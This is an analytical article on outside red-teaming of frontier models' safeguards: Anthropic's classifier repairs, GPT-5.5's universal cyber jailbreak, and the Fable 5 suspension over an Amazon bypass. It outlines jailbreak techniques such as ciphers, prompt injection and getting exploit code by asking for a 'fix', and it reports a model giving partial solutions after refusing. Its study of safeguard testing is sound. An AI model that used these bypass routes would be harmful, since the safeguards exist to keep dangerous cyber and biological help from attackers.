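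The redesign is more impressive, but outsiders have even less information about it. Rebuilding the safeguards against a whole class of attacks is the right response to a structural weakness, but it is slow. In the May safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but that new defence techniques or architectural changes would take weeks to months. Anthropic writes that the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, but doesn't say which were found when. If they found this jailbreak after deployment, the public product could have been exposed to it for weeks while Anthropic built the new design, unless a temporary fix was in place.

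Anthropic published a later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It combines separate classifiers with linear probes, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a strong result, but an attack that got such answers to only seven of the questions would not have counted as a success. The design may have developed from the September redesign, but Anthropic described that redesign too briefly for outsiders to tell.

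The testers had built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, and had "recently" used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one when Anthropic wrote the post. Anthropic writes that it is using the result to improve its safeguards, but doesn't claim to have blocked the jailbreak or say whether it worked on the product that customers were using at the time. Disclosing an open problem is to Anthropic's credit, but most readers might not recognise it as one because it appears in a list of ways in which the collaboration helped.

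Anthropic gives no total number of findings, no dates for them, no measure of the testers' effort and no severity ratings. It also doesn't say which findings came from the British institute and which from the American one. In a parallel post the same day, OpenAI did count the British institute's reports and said how long it took to fix one of the American institute's findings.

The most important omission is the results of retests. Anthropic writes that it kept giving the institutes its latest systems as it improved them, so they probably did attack repaired versions. But it reports no results from such attacks, even for the weaknesses it describes as patched. The short notices from AISI and NIST did not include any either.

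A retest also would not have shown whether the classifiers were running everywhere they should have been. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's later disclosure that they were not. Anthropic's staff reviewed the highest-risk conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors.

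### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answers

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 rested partly on jailbreaks being rare. Anthropic also argued that the known jailbreaks made the model worse at its task, so an attacker who got past the classifiers would get poorer help.

Anthropic had two pieces of evidence for this in May 2025. One was the public challenge, where answers from successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than an unprotected model's answers on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic noted that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, which probably explains much of the gap.

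The other was a trial in which 24 people with no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and a jailbreak written by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. Technical trouble delayed the jailbreak group, which received an extra day to compensate. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would give the same result.

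A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the question much more broadly in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. All four authors work at Anthropic. They collected 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, published work and the company's partnerships with the two government institutes, and tried them on five Claude models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, much as a determined attacker would.

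More capable models lost less of their normal score. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. With a 7.7% loss, a model that normally gets 80 questions in 100 right would get about 74. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least.

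Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the performance loss from jailbreaks when they argue that a frontier model is safe to release. That removes one of the arguments Anthropic had used for Opus 4, though it does not show that the May 2025 trial was wrong, because writing a long plan is quite different from choosing among listed answers. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. The benchmark questions were also harmless, and the researchers assume that answers to harmful ones would hold up equally well. Still, a developer that wants to rely on degraded answers now has to demonstrate the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

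Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the jailbreaks got past the latest deployed classifier, which provides a partial check on the September repairs. They used 25 harmful biology requests on each of three protected models. Most of the jailbreaks almost always failed, which is good evidence that the classifier worked against most known attacks.

A few attacks succeeded. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. When Anthropic's researchers ran it, 92% to 100% of the requests got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance.

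Two other results bear on claims Anthropic made in September. It had written that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", yet some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests past the classifier. The ciphers reduced the models' performance by about a third, and some of the exchanges that got through may have contained answers too garbled to be harmful. A prompt injection that the researchers attribute to a red-teaming organisation got 84% of requests through on two of the three models and reduced performance by only 10% to 14%. It belongs to the same broad family as the attacks Anthropic said it had patched, but it may be a newer discovery. Without dates or descriptions for the original findings, outsiders can't tell whether an old fix failed or the testers found a new attack.

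## GPT-5.5: a jailbreak whose fix could not be checked

In April 2026 OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for cyber attacks in GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but the institute could not check whether the changes worked because of a fault in the version OpenAI supplied. OpenAI still released the model on 23 April. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reported in 2025 that an outside tester had tried to check a fix and been unable to.

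### Why so much depended on the cyber safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model's cybersecurity capability as "High", below "Critical", the level at which it could attack many well-defended systems without human help. UK AISI tested the model on a simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and the model sometimes completed all of them. Irregular, a security company, judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers.

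Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability to GPT-5.5, to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 much more widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get it first and software developers later. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep the most dangerous abilities from most of these users. Security professionals could apply for a version with fewer restrictions through a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

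The safeguards had the same layers as those on ChatGPT Agent: refusal training, a fast classifier, a slower monitor and action against accounts. The monitor was supposed to block clearly harmful answers. It was also supposed to stop users outside the vetting programme from running large automated searches for software flaws or trying to chain several flaws into one attack.

OpenAI called this its "strongest set of safeguards to date", which may be true of the whole system, but the model's own training had not clearly improved. On difficult examples drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed the cyber policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so the error rate was twice as high for GPT-5.5. Some of those errors may have been refusals of legitimate requests, since the examples included both legitimate and prohibited ones. On artificial examples, the two models scored about the same.

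### Six hours of expert work

In a four-sentence account, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for these safeguards. The jailbreak drew "violative content" from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model uses tools and carries out a task over many exchanges. It took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop.

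This is more informative than OpenAI's 2025 cards, which never explained what "universal" meant. Here it means every query on OpenAI's list, though OpenAI doesn't say how long the list was or how good the answers were. "Violative" means only that the answers broke OpenAI's policy, whereas Clymer and colleagues would compare them with an unrestricted model's answers. An attack could get violative answers to every query and still give the attacker worse help than an unrestricted model would.

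The agentic result is more worrying because a monitor has many chances to interrupt a long task. If an attack evaded the monitor 90% of the time at each step, and the monitor checked each step independently, the attack would get through 20 steps only about 12% of the time. A jailbreak that works throughout long tasks therefore has to be very reliable at each step. OpenAI doesn't say how long the institute's tasks were or how often the attack succeeded, so the reliability of this jailbreak is unclear.

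The six-hour figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many experts took part, or whether they had the same inside access and exemption from bans as UK AISI's testers had in 2025. If they had neither, six hours would be alarming.

After the finding, OpenAI made "several updates to the safeguard stack". UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because of what OpenAI calls a configuration issue in the version provided.

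Both OpenAI and UK AISI have reported the jailbreak, so there is no real doubt about it. No public evidence shows whether the repair worked. UK AISI was unable to check it, but that does not suggest that it failed. OpenAI says that it updated the safeguards, not that the updates stopped the attack. OpenAI could have tested this alone by replaying UK AISI's prompts against the final configuration. It probably did, but it reports no result.

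OpenAI doesn't describe the configuration issue either. One of the safeguards might have been switched off in the test version, for example, or set differently than in the public one. It also isn't clear when anyone noticed the problem, or whether that left OpenAI enough time to send a working version before launch.

Even a successful check might not have covered every way of accessing the model. On 24 April, OpenAI (2026) updated the card with information on safeguards for the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Those companies can send OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which lets it act against one person instead of a whole business. OpenAI presents this as optional, so account-level enforcement may work less well for some products than others. The update left the passage on UK AISI's test unchanged.

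### The institute's account a week later

UK AISI published its own account on 30 April. This was a step forward from September 2025, when it referred readers to the companies' posts for the substance of its findings, but the account was mainly about GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

Press reports suggest that the institute confirmed OpenAI's description without adding much. The summary in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* matches the system card almost word for word: a universal jailbreak, all the malicious queries OpenAI provided, multi-turn agentic settings, and a configuration issue that prevented verification. OpenAI and the institute may well have agreed on the wording. If so, the institute's account shows that it stands behind the finding, but it is not a separate description of what happened.

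The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the configuration issue "in the deployed version", which would mean that the public product had the fault. But OpenAI's phrase, "the version provided", refers to what the testers received. The Decoder's wording is probably a loose paraphrase, since nothing else in its article suggests a fault in the public product. The Decoder's heading also goes further than OpenAI's card by saying that the jailbreak bypassed every safeguard. OpenAI doesn't mention the institute testing account bans, which may take effect only after repeated suspicious requests.

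Axios's article of 5 May covered the institute's results on the model's hacking ability and noted that OpenAI had placed "strict guardrails" on the public versions. It did not mention that the same institute had jailbroken the model, getting past those guardrails after six hours of work.

The accounts also differ on how many times GPT-5.5 completely succeeded on the simulated corporate network. OpenAI's card reports one success in ten attempts, while Axios and The Decoder, reporting AISI's account, give two. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three. AISI attributes a similar rise for Mythos Preview to testing a newer version of that model, but does not explain the rise for GPT-5.5.

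### "All verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks"

OpenAI also had outside experts attack the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns. It reports that "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked" in the configuration it launched. This is more precise than its July 2025 statement that seven attacks "were all patched", because it specifies the configuration. However, it covers only jailbreaks that were found in these campaigns, verified and rated high-severity.

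"These campaigns" refers to the external red-teaming campaigns, which OpenAI describes separately from UK AISI's work. The sentence therefore doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak and can't substitute for the missing retest.

OpenAI doesn't say who verified the jailbreaks. Verifying one presumably means reproducing the attack and confirming that the answer is harmful. OpenAI made these judgements itself for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so it may have done so again. The process matters because some jailbreaks work only occasionally. If a tester succeeds once and a reviewer can't repeat it, the attack may never be counted, even though a criminal could keep trying until it worked.

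The severity threshold is also unclear. The testers used prompts and rubrics intended to probe OpenAI's policy boundary for high-severity help. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote them or who scored the results, but it set the policy boundary, so it at least partly determined the threshold.

OpenAI also does not say who ran the final check. It claims only that the outside campaigns "helped validate changes" and confirmed that later configurations better resisted "previously observed jailbreak strategies". The AI policy newsletter *Transformer* took this to mean that the campaigns had confirmed the result (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). That is a natural reading, but the last step could also have been OpenAI's staff replaying old attacks, which is a weaker check than a retest by the people who found them.

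OpenAI also did not publish the size of the campaigns. Suppose the testers filed 60 reports, reviewers reproduced 20 of the attacks, and five of those counted as high-severity. If the launch configuration blocked those five, OpenAI's sentence would be true whatever happened to the other 55. It would also be true if there had been only one high-severity jailbreak. For GPT-5, OpenAI had published the number of biology testers, their hours and their reports, and how many of the reports it considered serious, but it published none of these figures for GPT-5.5.

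OpenAI also didn't name the firms. The card names several outside organisations, but OpenAI credits Irregular, CAISI and the non-profit SecureBio with measuring the model's capabilities, and Apollo Research with looking for deceptive behaviour. UK AISI is the only named organisation that OpenAI says attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that it found a jailbreak.

### The biological safeguards

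OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. It reports that "sustained expert jailbreaking could elicit model-level failures", meaning experts got the model itself to produce answers it should have refused. The monitor then identified "the relevant high-priority jailbreaks", and the launch configuration blocked the verified high-severity ones.

Layered safeguards should work this way, but it meant that only the monitor kept those experts from getting the answers in real time. OpenAI doesn't say how many failures occurred, how many counted as relevant, or whether the monitor missed any that OpenAI considered less important. As in the cyber campaigns, it names no firms. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had covered the jailbreaks its testers found, but there were presumably many more that they hadn't found.

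SecureBio's work doesn't fill this gap. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April with the biological content filters disabled, so it could observe how readily the model refused, but not whether the monitor would have caught requests the model didn't refuse. Both OpenAI's card and SecureBio's report state that SecureBio did not systematically assess resistance to jailbreaks and was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

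SecureBio's report is less reassuring than OpenAI's summary of it. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the model. OpenAI's summary includes their finding that the model generally recognised high-risk prompts and withheld practical detail, but omits their finding that "refusals could be weakened by varying prompt construction". It also omits that, in some automated tests, the model declined a task and then gave part of the solution anyway.

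OpenAI and SecureBio also differ on how the tested versions compare with earlier models. OpenAI says they had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. SecureBio describes their behaviour as "consistent with" models such as GPT-5.4, and notes that differences in guardrails made direct comparison difficult. OpenAI's summary is more flattering, though OpenAI may have been working from an earlier draft, or both may be defensible summaries of a mixed result.

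Readers can see these differences only because SecureBio published its findings. In a separate statement of principles, SecureBio writes that it publishes reports alongside developers' own so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers see a report in advance and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on what it finds.

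CAISI's reported work on GPT-5.5 covered capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. It received a version representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. When the first refused a cyber request, the testers used the second. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could have overcome the refusal. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

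OpenAI left some of the search for biological jailbreaks until after release. It offered a $25,000 bounty for a universal jailbreak that could defeat a set of biosafety challenges. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and said testing of GPT-5.5 would end on July 27. The higher reward might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wanted more applicants. OpenAI gave no results when it announced the change, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so anyone who succeeded could not freely say so.

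### Releasing before the check

The day after the launch, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release. "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word", he wrote. Hashim acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans offered further protection. But he objected that OpenAI had assessed its own work and made the final decision, with no obligation to listen to the institute. He thought Anthropic could have done the same.

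Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about the repair. He argued that if UK AISI could break through in six hours, a team of similar skill could probably break through the repaired version in only modestly more time. This is plausible if OpenAI blocked one attack and its close variants, but less so if it made a deeper repair. The retest would have helped to settle which kind of repair OpenAI made.

Hashim's article includes no response from OpenAI. OpenAI comes closest to a defence in the system card, where it writes that its internal safety advisory group found that the cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The group based this finding on an internal version of the safeguards report. It presumably knew that UK AISI had been unable to check the final configuration, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight the group gave this. OpenAI also writes that it "remains committed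 to working with UK AISI on safeguards", but it doesn't promise to retry the check or publish the result.

There is a reasonable case for the release. GPT-5.5 was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, few criminals have the skills of UK AISI's testers, and defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed in the card that the check had failed.

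These arguments justify a release without a full retest, which might have taken weeks, better than they justify one without any outside check. UK AISI already had a working attack, and once it had a correctly configured version, rerunning that attack would probably have taken hours. The rerun would have shown whether the known attack still worked, though not whether the safeguards could withstand new ones. OpenAI gives no reason why the launch could not wait for that, and UK AISI had no legal power to delay it.

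A wide release of GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview would be safe only if the model's safeguards held or its abilities posed little danger. The institute had defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards once and had been unable to test the repaired version. The similarity between the two models' abilities therefore doesn't support The Decoder's suggestion, drawn from the institute's results, that Anthropic didn't need to restrict Mythos Preview.

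## Claude Fable 5: no universal jailbreak reported, then a government suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to date in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with extra safeguards, and anyone could use it. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

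Anthropic protested that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Its system card supports this but also describes several partial successes, one of which UK AISI achieved in only a few hours.

### The model behind the classifiers

Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because its underlying model, Mythos 5, was very good at hacking. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general release, did so in 8.8%. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. They completed it in six of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had.

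When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so Fable 5 should be about as useful for hacking as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A user can therefore get past the classifiers and reach only something harmless, and much of the later argument was about whether Amazon's researchers had done that.

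### What the outside testers found

In the system card, Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which let the model complete one cyber task, from universal jailbreaks, which "unblock most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. Most testers worked from a set of tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

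UK AISI tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, which was an improvement on the test conditions for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also published the institute's findings in the institute's own words, which it had not done for Opus 4. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive cyber work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps" of a malicious task. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were modifying the attack and thought it might succeed.

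The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a compressed period and that the testers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks. For these reasons, it said, the time the testers took did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models. Testing was continuing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic revised the card on 11 and 25 June but lists no change to this passage, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the modified attack worked.

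For every other tester, the card gives Anthropic's account of the results.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some steps of agentic tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
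| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
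| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | Not given | No harmful answers to single requests |

The largest effort was the public bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, but participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe that Anthropic had trained separately for Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that participants spent around 1,000 hours, which works out to one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations rather than careful new attacks.

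Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5, but none succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants in both bounties could not use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, and could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Real attackers can rewind, as Anthropic notes elsewhere in the card. Anthropic also acknowledges that the private bounty's identity checks and short duration kept the number of attempts low.

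Trajectory Labs had the most success of the private firms. It got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, to complete an offensive task by exploiting a vulnerability in Firefox, but the strategy did not work on most of the other tasks. The firm had developed the attack against earlier safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. It then spent about five days on the automated method that UK AISI had announced in February. It found no universal jailbreak, but did get some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks.

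The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, but UK AISI got answers within hours. The most likely explanation is that UK AISI's experts built a new attack, while the partner used ones that any developer could have trained its classifiers to recognise. Someone copying a prompt from the internet in June 2026 would probably have failed, but the partner's result is little evidence of how a skilled team would have done.

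Anthropic's own automated test gives the clearest comparison between models. An AI agent tried to get each model to complete short cyber tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could rewind after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The improvement is large, but Anthropic built the attacker, trained the defences and used the test to improve those defences.

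### How seven results became one sentence

On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

The system card supports the claim that there was no universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, since nobody had unlocked most or all cyber tasks. But in the findings that Anthropic quotes, UK AISI does not use the word "universal" or say whether it found such a jailbreak. Its jailbreak for single questions worked in more than one area of hacking, so it might have qualified under the looser definition that the institute has used elsewhere. The institute does not say what share of its questions the model answered.

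Journalists repeated the summary but left out the partial successes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. That figure probably comes from the public bounty, in which case testers spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) attributed the "thousands of hours" to the US government, UK AISI and third parties, but Anthropic had included its own staff in the total, so the outsiders' share could be much smaller.

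In the same statement, Anthropic claimed that the tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. The automated test and the unnamed partner's results support this, but UK AISI's results do not, because the institute had specifically said that they were not comparable with its tests of other models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares UK AISI's results with the six hours the institute needed for GPT-5.5, as evidence that jailbreaks have become easier to find, but the institute's caveat rules out that comparison too.

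Anthropic says in its statement that it worked with the US government to attack the safeguards before launch, but the card's section on these tests doesn't name an American agency. The unnamed partner might be an American agency or another private firm. Readers therefore can't tell what the government's own testers had found before the government acted on a report from Amazon.

### From Amazon's call to the return of Fable 5

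Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy discussed the finding with the White House by phone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the models, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

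Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog when the shutdown reached users (Willison, 2026). His script, which queried Fable 5 about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department had never before used export controls in this way to restrict an AI model.

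### Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic asked Moussouris to review the report, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for her opinion.

In a post that Willison quotes, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. With further manual work, the researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

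Anthropic argued that this technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour, and that the behaviour gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

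Others in the security field broadly agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model that finds flaws, repairs them and tests the repairs, and Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

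The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique was. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, so it is not surprising that other models could find them. A better test would use code whose flaws only a model like Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 revealed those flaws while "fixing" the code, the bypass would be serious. Anthropic writes that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it doesn't report a test of this kind.

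The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic. In a post shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic listed fixing simple flaws as benign and exploit development among the high-risk cyber activities that its classifiers should block, because attackers and legitimate testers both do it. Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report "a borderline case" and "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is reasonable if the code only confirmed that a repair had worked, but less so if an attacker could have used it against an unrepaired system.

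Anthropic also had to answer a second alleged jailbreak, which a well-known jailbreaker called "Pliny the Liberator" announced days after Fable 5's launch. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. The first claim is plausible because Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and a user could easily mistake one model's answer for the other's. Anthropic also pointed out that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers. It said a wider review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced truly dangerous content, though only Anthropic can see the records that would confirm this.

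### The government's case

The government gave a much less detailed explanation. According to Anthropic, the directive did not specify the national security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Axios said the report showed that Amazon could reach parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw.

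An administration official also told Axios that the administration did not view other companies' models as national security threats. This suggests a stronger argument than the published descriptions of Amazon's report provide. If only Mythos-level models are dangerous, then Fable 5's safeguards are all that keeps the public from using those abilities. A way around them matters even if the first outputs it produces are harmless, because the next user may ask for something worse. On this view, it doesn't matter that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same code, because Haiku has no dangerous abilities for its safeguards to block.

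That argument justifies urgent testing, but it would justify a suspension only if the hole in the safeguards gave access to the dangerous abilities. Two weeks after the directive, CNAS still described the hole's severity as contested. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released without the relevant safeguards. Because Mythos 5 had no such safeguards to bypass, the hole can't have been the whole reason for restricting it, and the government was presumably also worried about foreign access to its abilities.

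CNAS and Anthropic give different accounts of what Anthropic knew and when. CNAS writes that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If so, Anthropic had a chance to respond and declined to take the model down. Anthropic understood that somebody had shared one potential jailbreak with the government, and presented the directive as abrupt. By its account, it first saw the technique at about the time it received the order.

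Personal relations may also have mattered. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Another person told Axios that the government had in effect created a licensing system, because no company would now want to cross the White House.

### Why the word "universal" carried so much weight

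Anthropic had assumed from the start that people would find narrow jailbreaks. It planned to ensure that any jailbreak was either narrow or took a lot of resources to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones people still found. For this monitoring, it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. A narrow jailbreak three days after launch fit this plan, but a universal one that took few resources to produce would have meant the plan had failed. For Anthropic, whether anything had gone wrong therefore depended on whether Amazon's technique was universal.

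The government had no published threshold of this kind. Anthropic warned that if a narrow potential jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no developer could release one. The record supports this. By the end of 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and in 2026 it found one in GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST also published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

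However, a jailbreak's breadth is a poor measure of its danger. A narrow jailbreak that only found unknown flaws in hospital software could be disastrous, while a universal jailbreak of a weak model might do no harm. By calling Amazon's technique narrow, Anthropic ruled out the worst kind of jailbreak, but it still needed the comparison with other models to show that the technique was not dangerous.

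Amazon's technique was narrow by any of the usual definitions, since it worked on one kind of request. UK AISI's jailbreak is harder to classify. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, then grades its breadth by whether it works on one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many across several fields. UK AISI's attack on single questions might well fall in the middle grade. It also produced answers to openly offensive questions, whereas Moussouris describes Amazon's requests as defensive. Judging by the published descriptions, UK AISI's finding was more serious. Anthropic had included that finding in the system card on launch day, but the government suspended the model over Amazon's finding.

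### "Over 99%" and "extraordinarily strong"

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. In its 30 June post, Anthropic made two claims about the repaired safeguards that outsiders largely cannot verify.

Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It does not say how many cases the test included, how much they varied or who ran it. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would block a reworded version that Amazon's researchers might devise. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon but mentions no retest by the people who found the bypass.

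An attacker could still get past a 99% block rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker first. Anthropic also says that answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the technique was never much of a threat, and the remaining 1% hardly matters.

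Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. The classifier closed off one way to get answers that, by Anthropic's own account, many other models would give, but defenders also lost some useful help.

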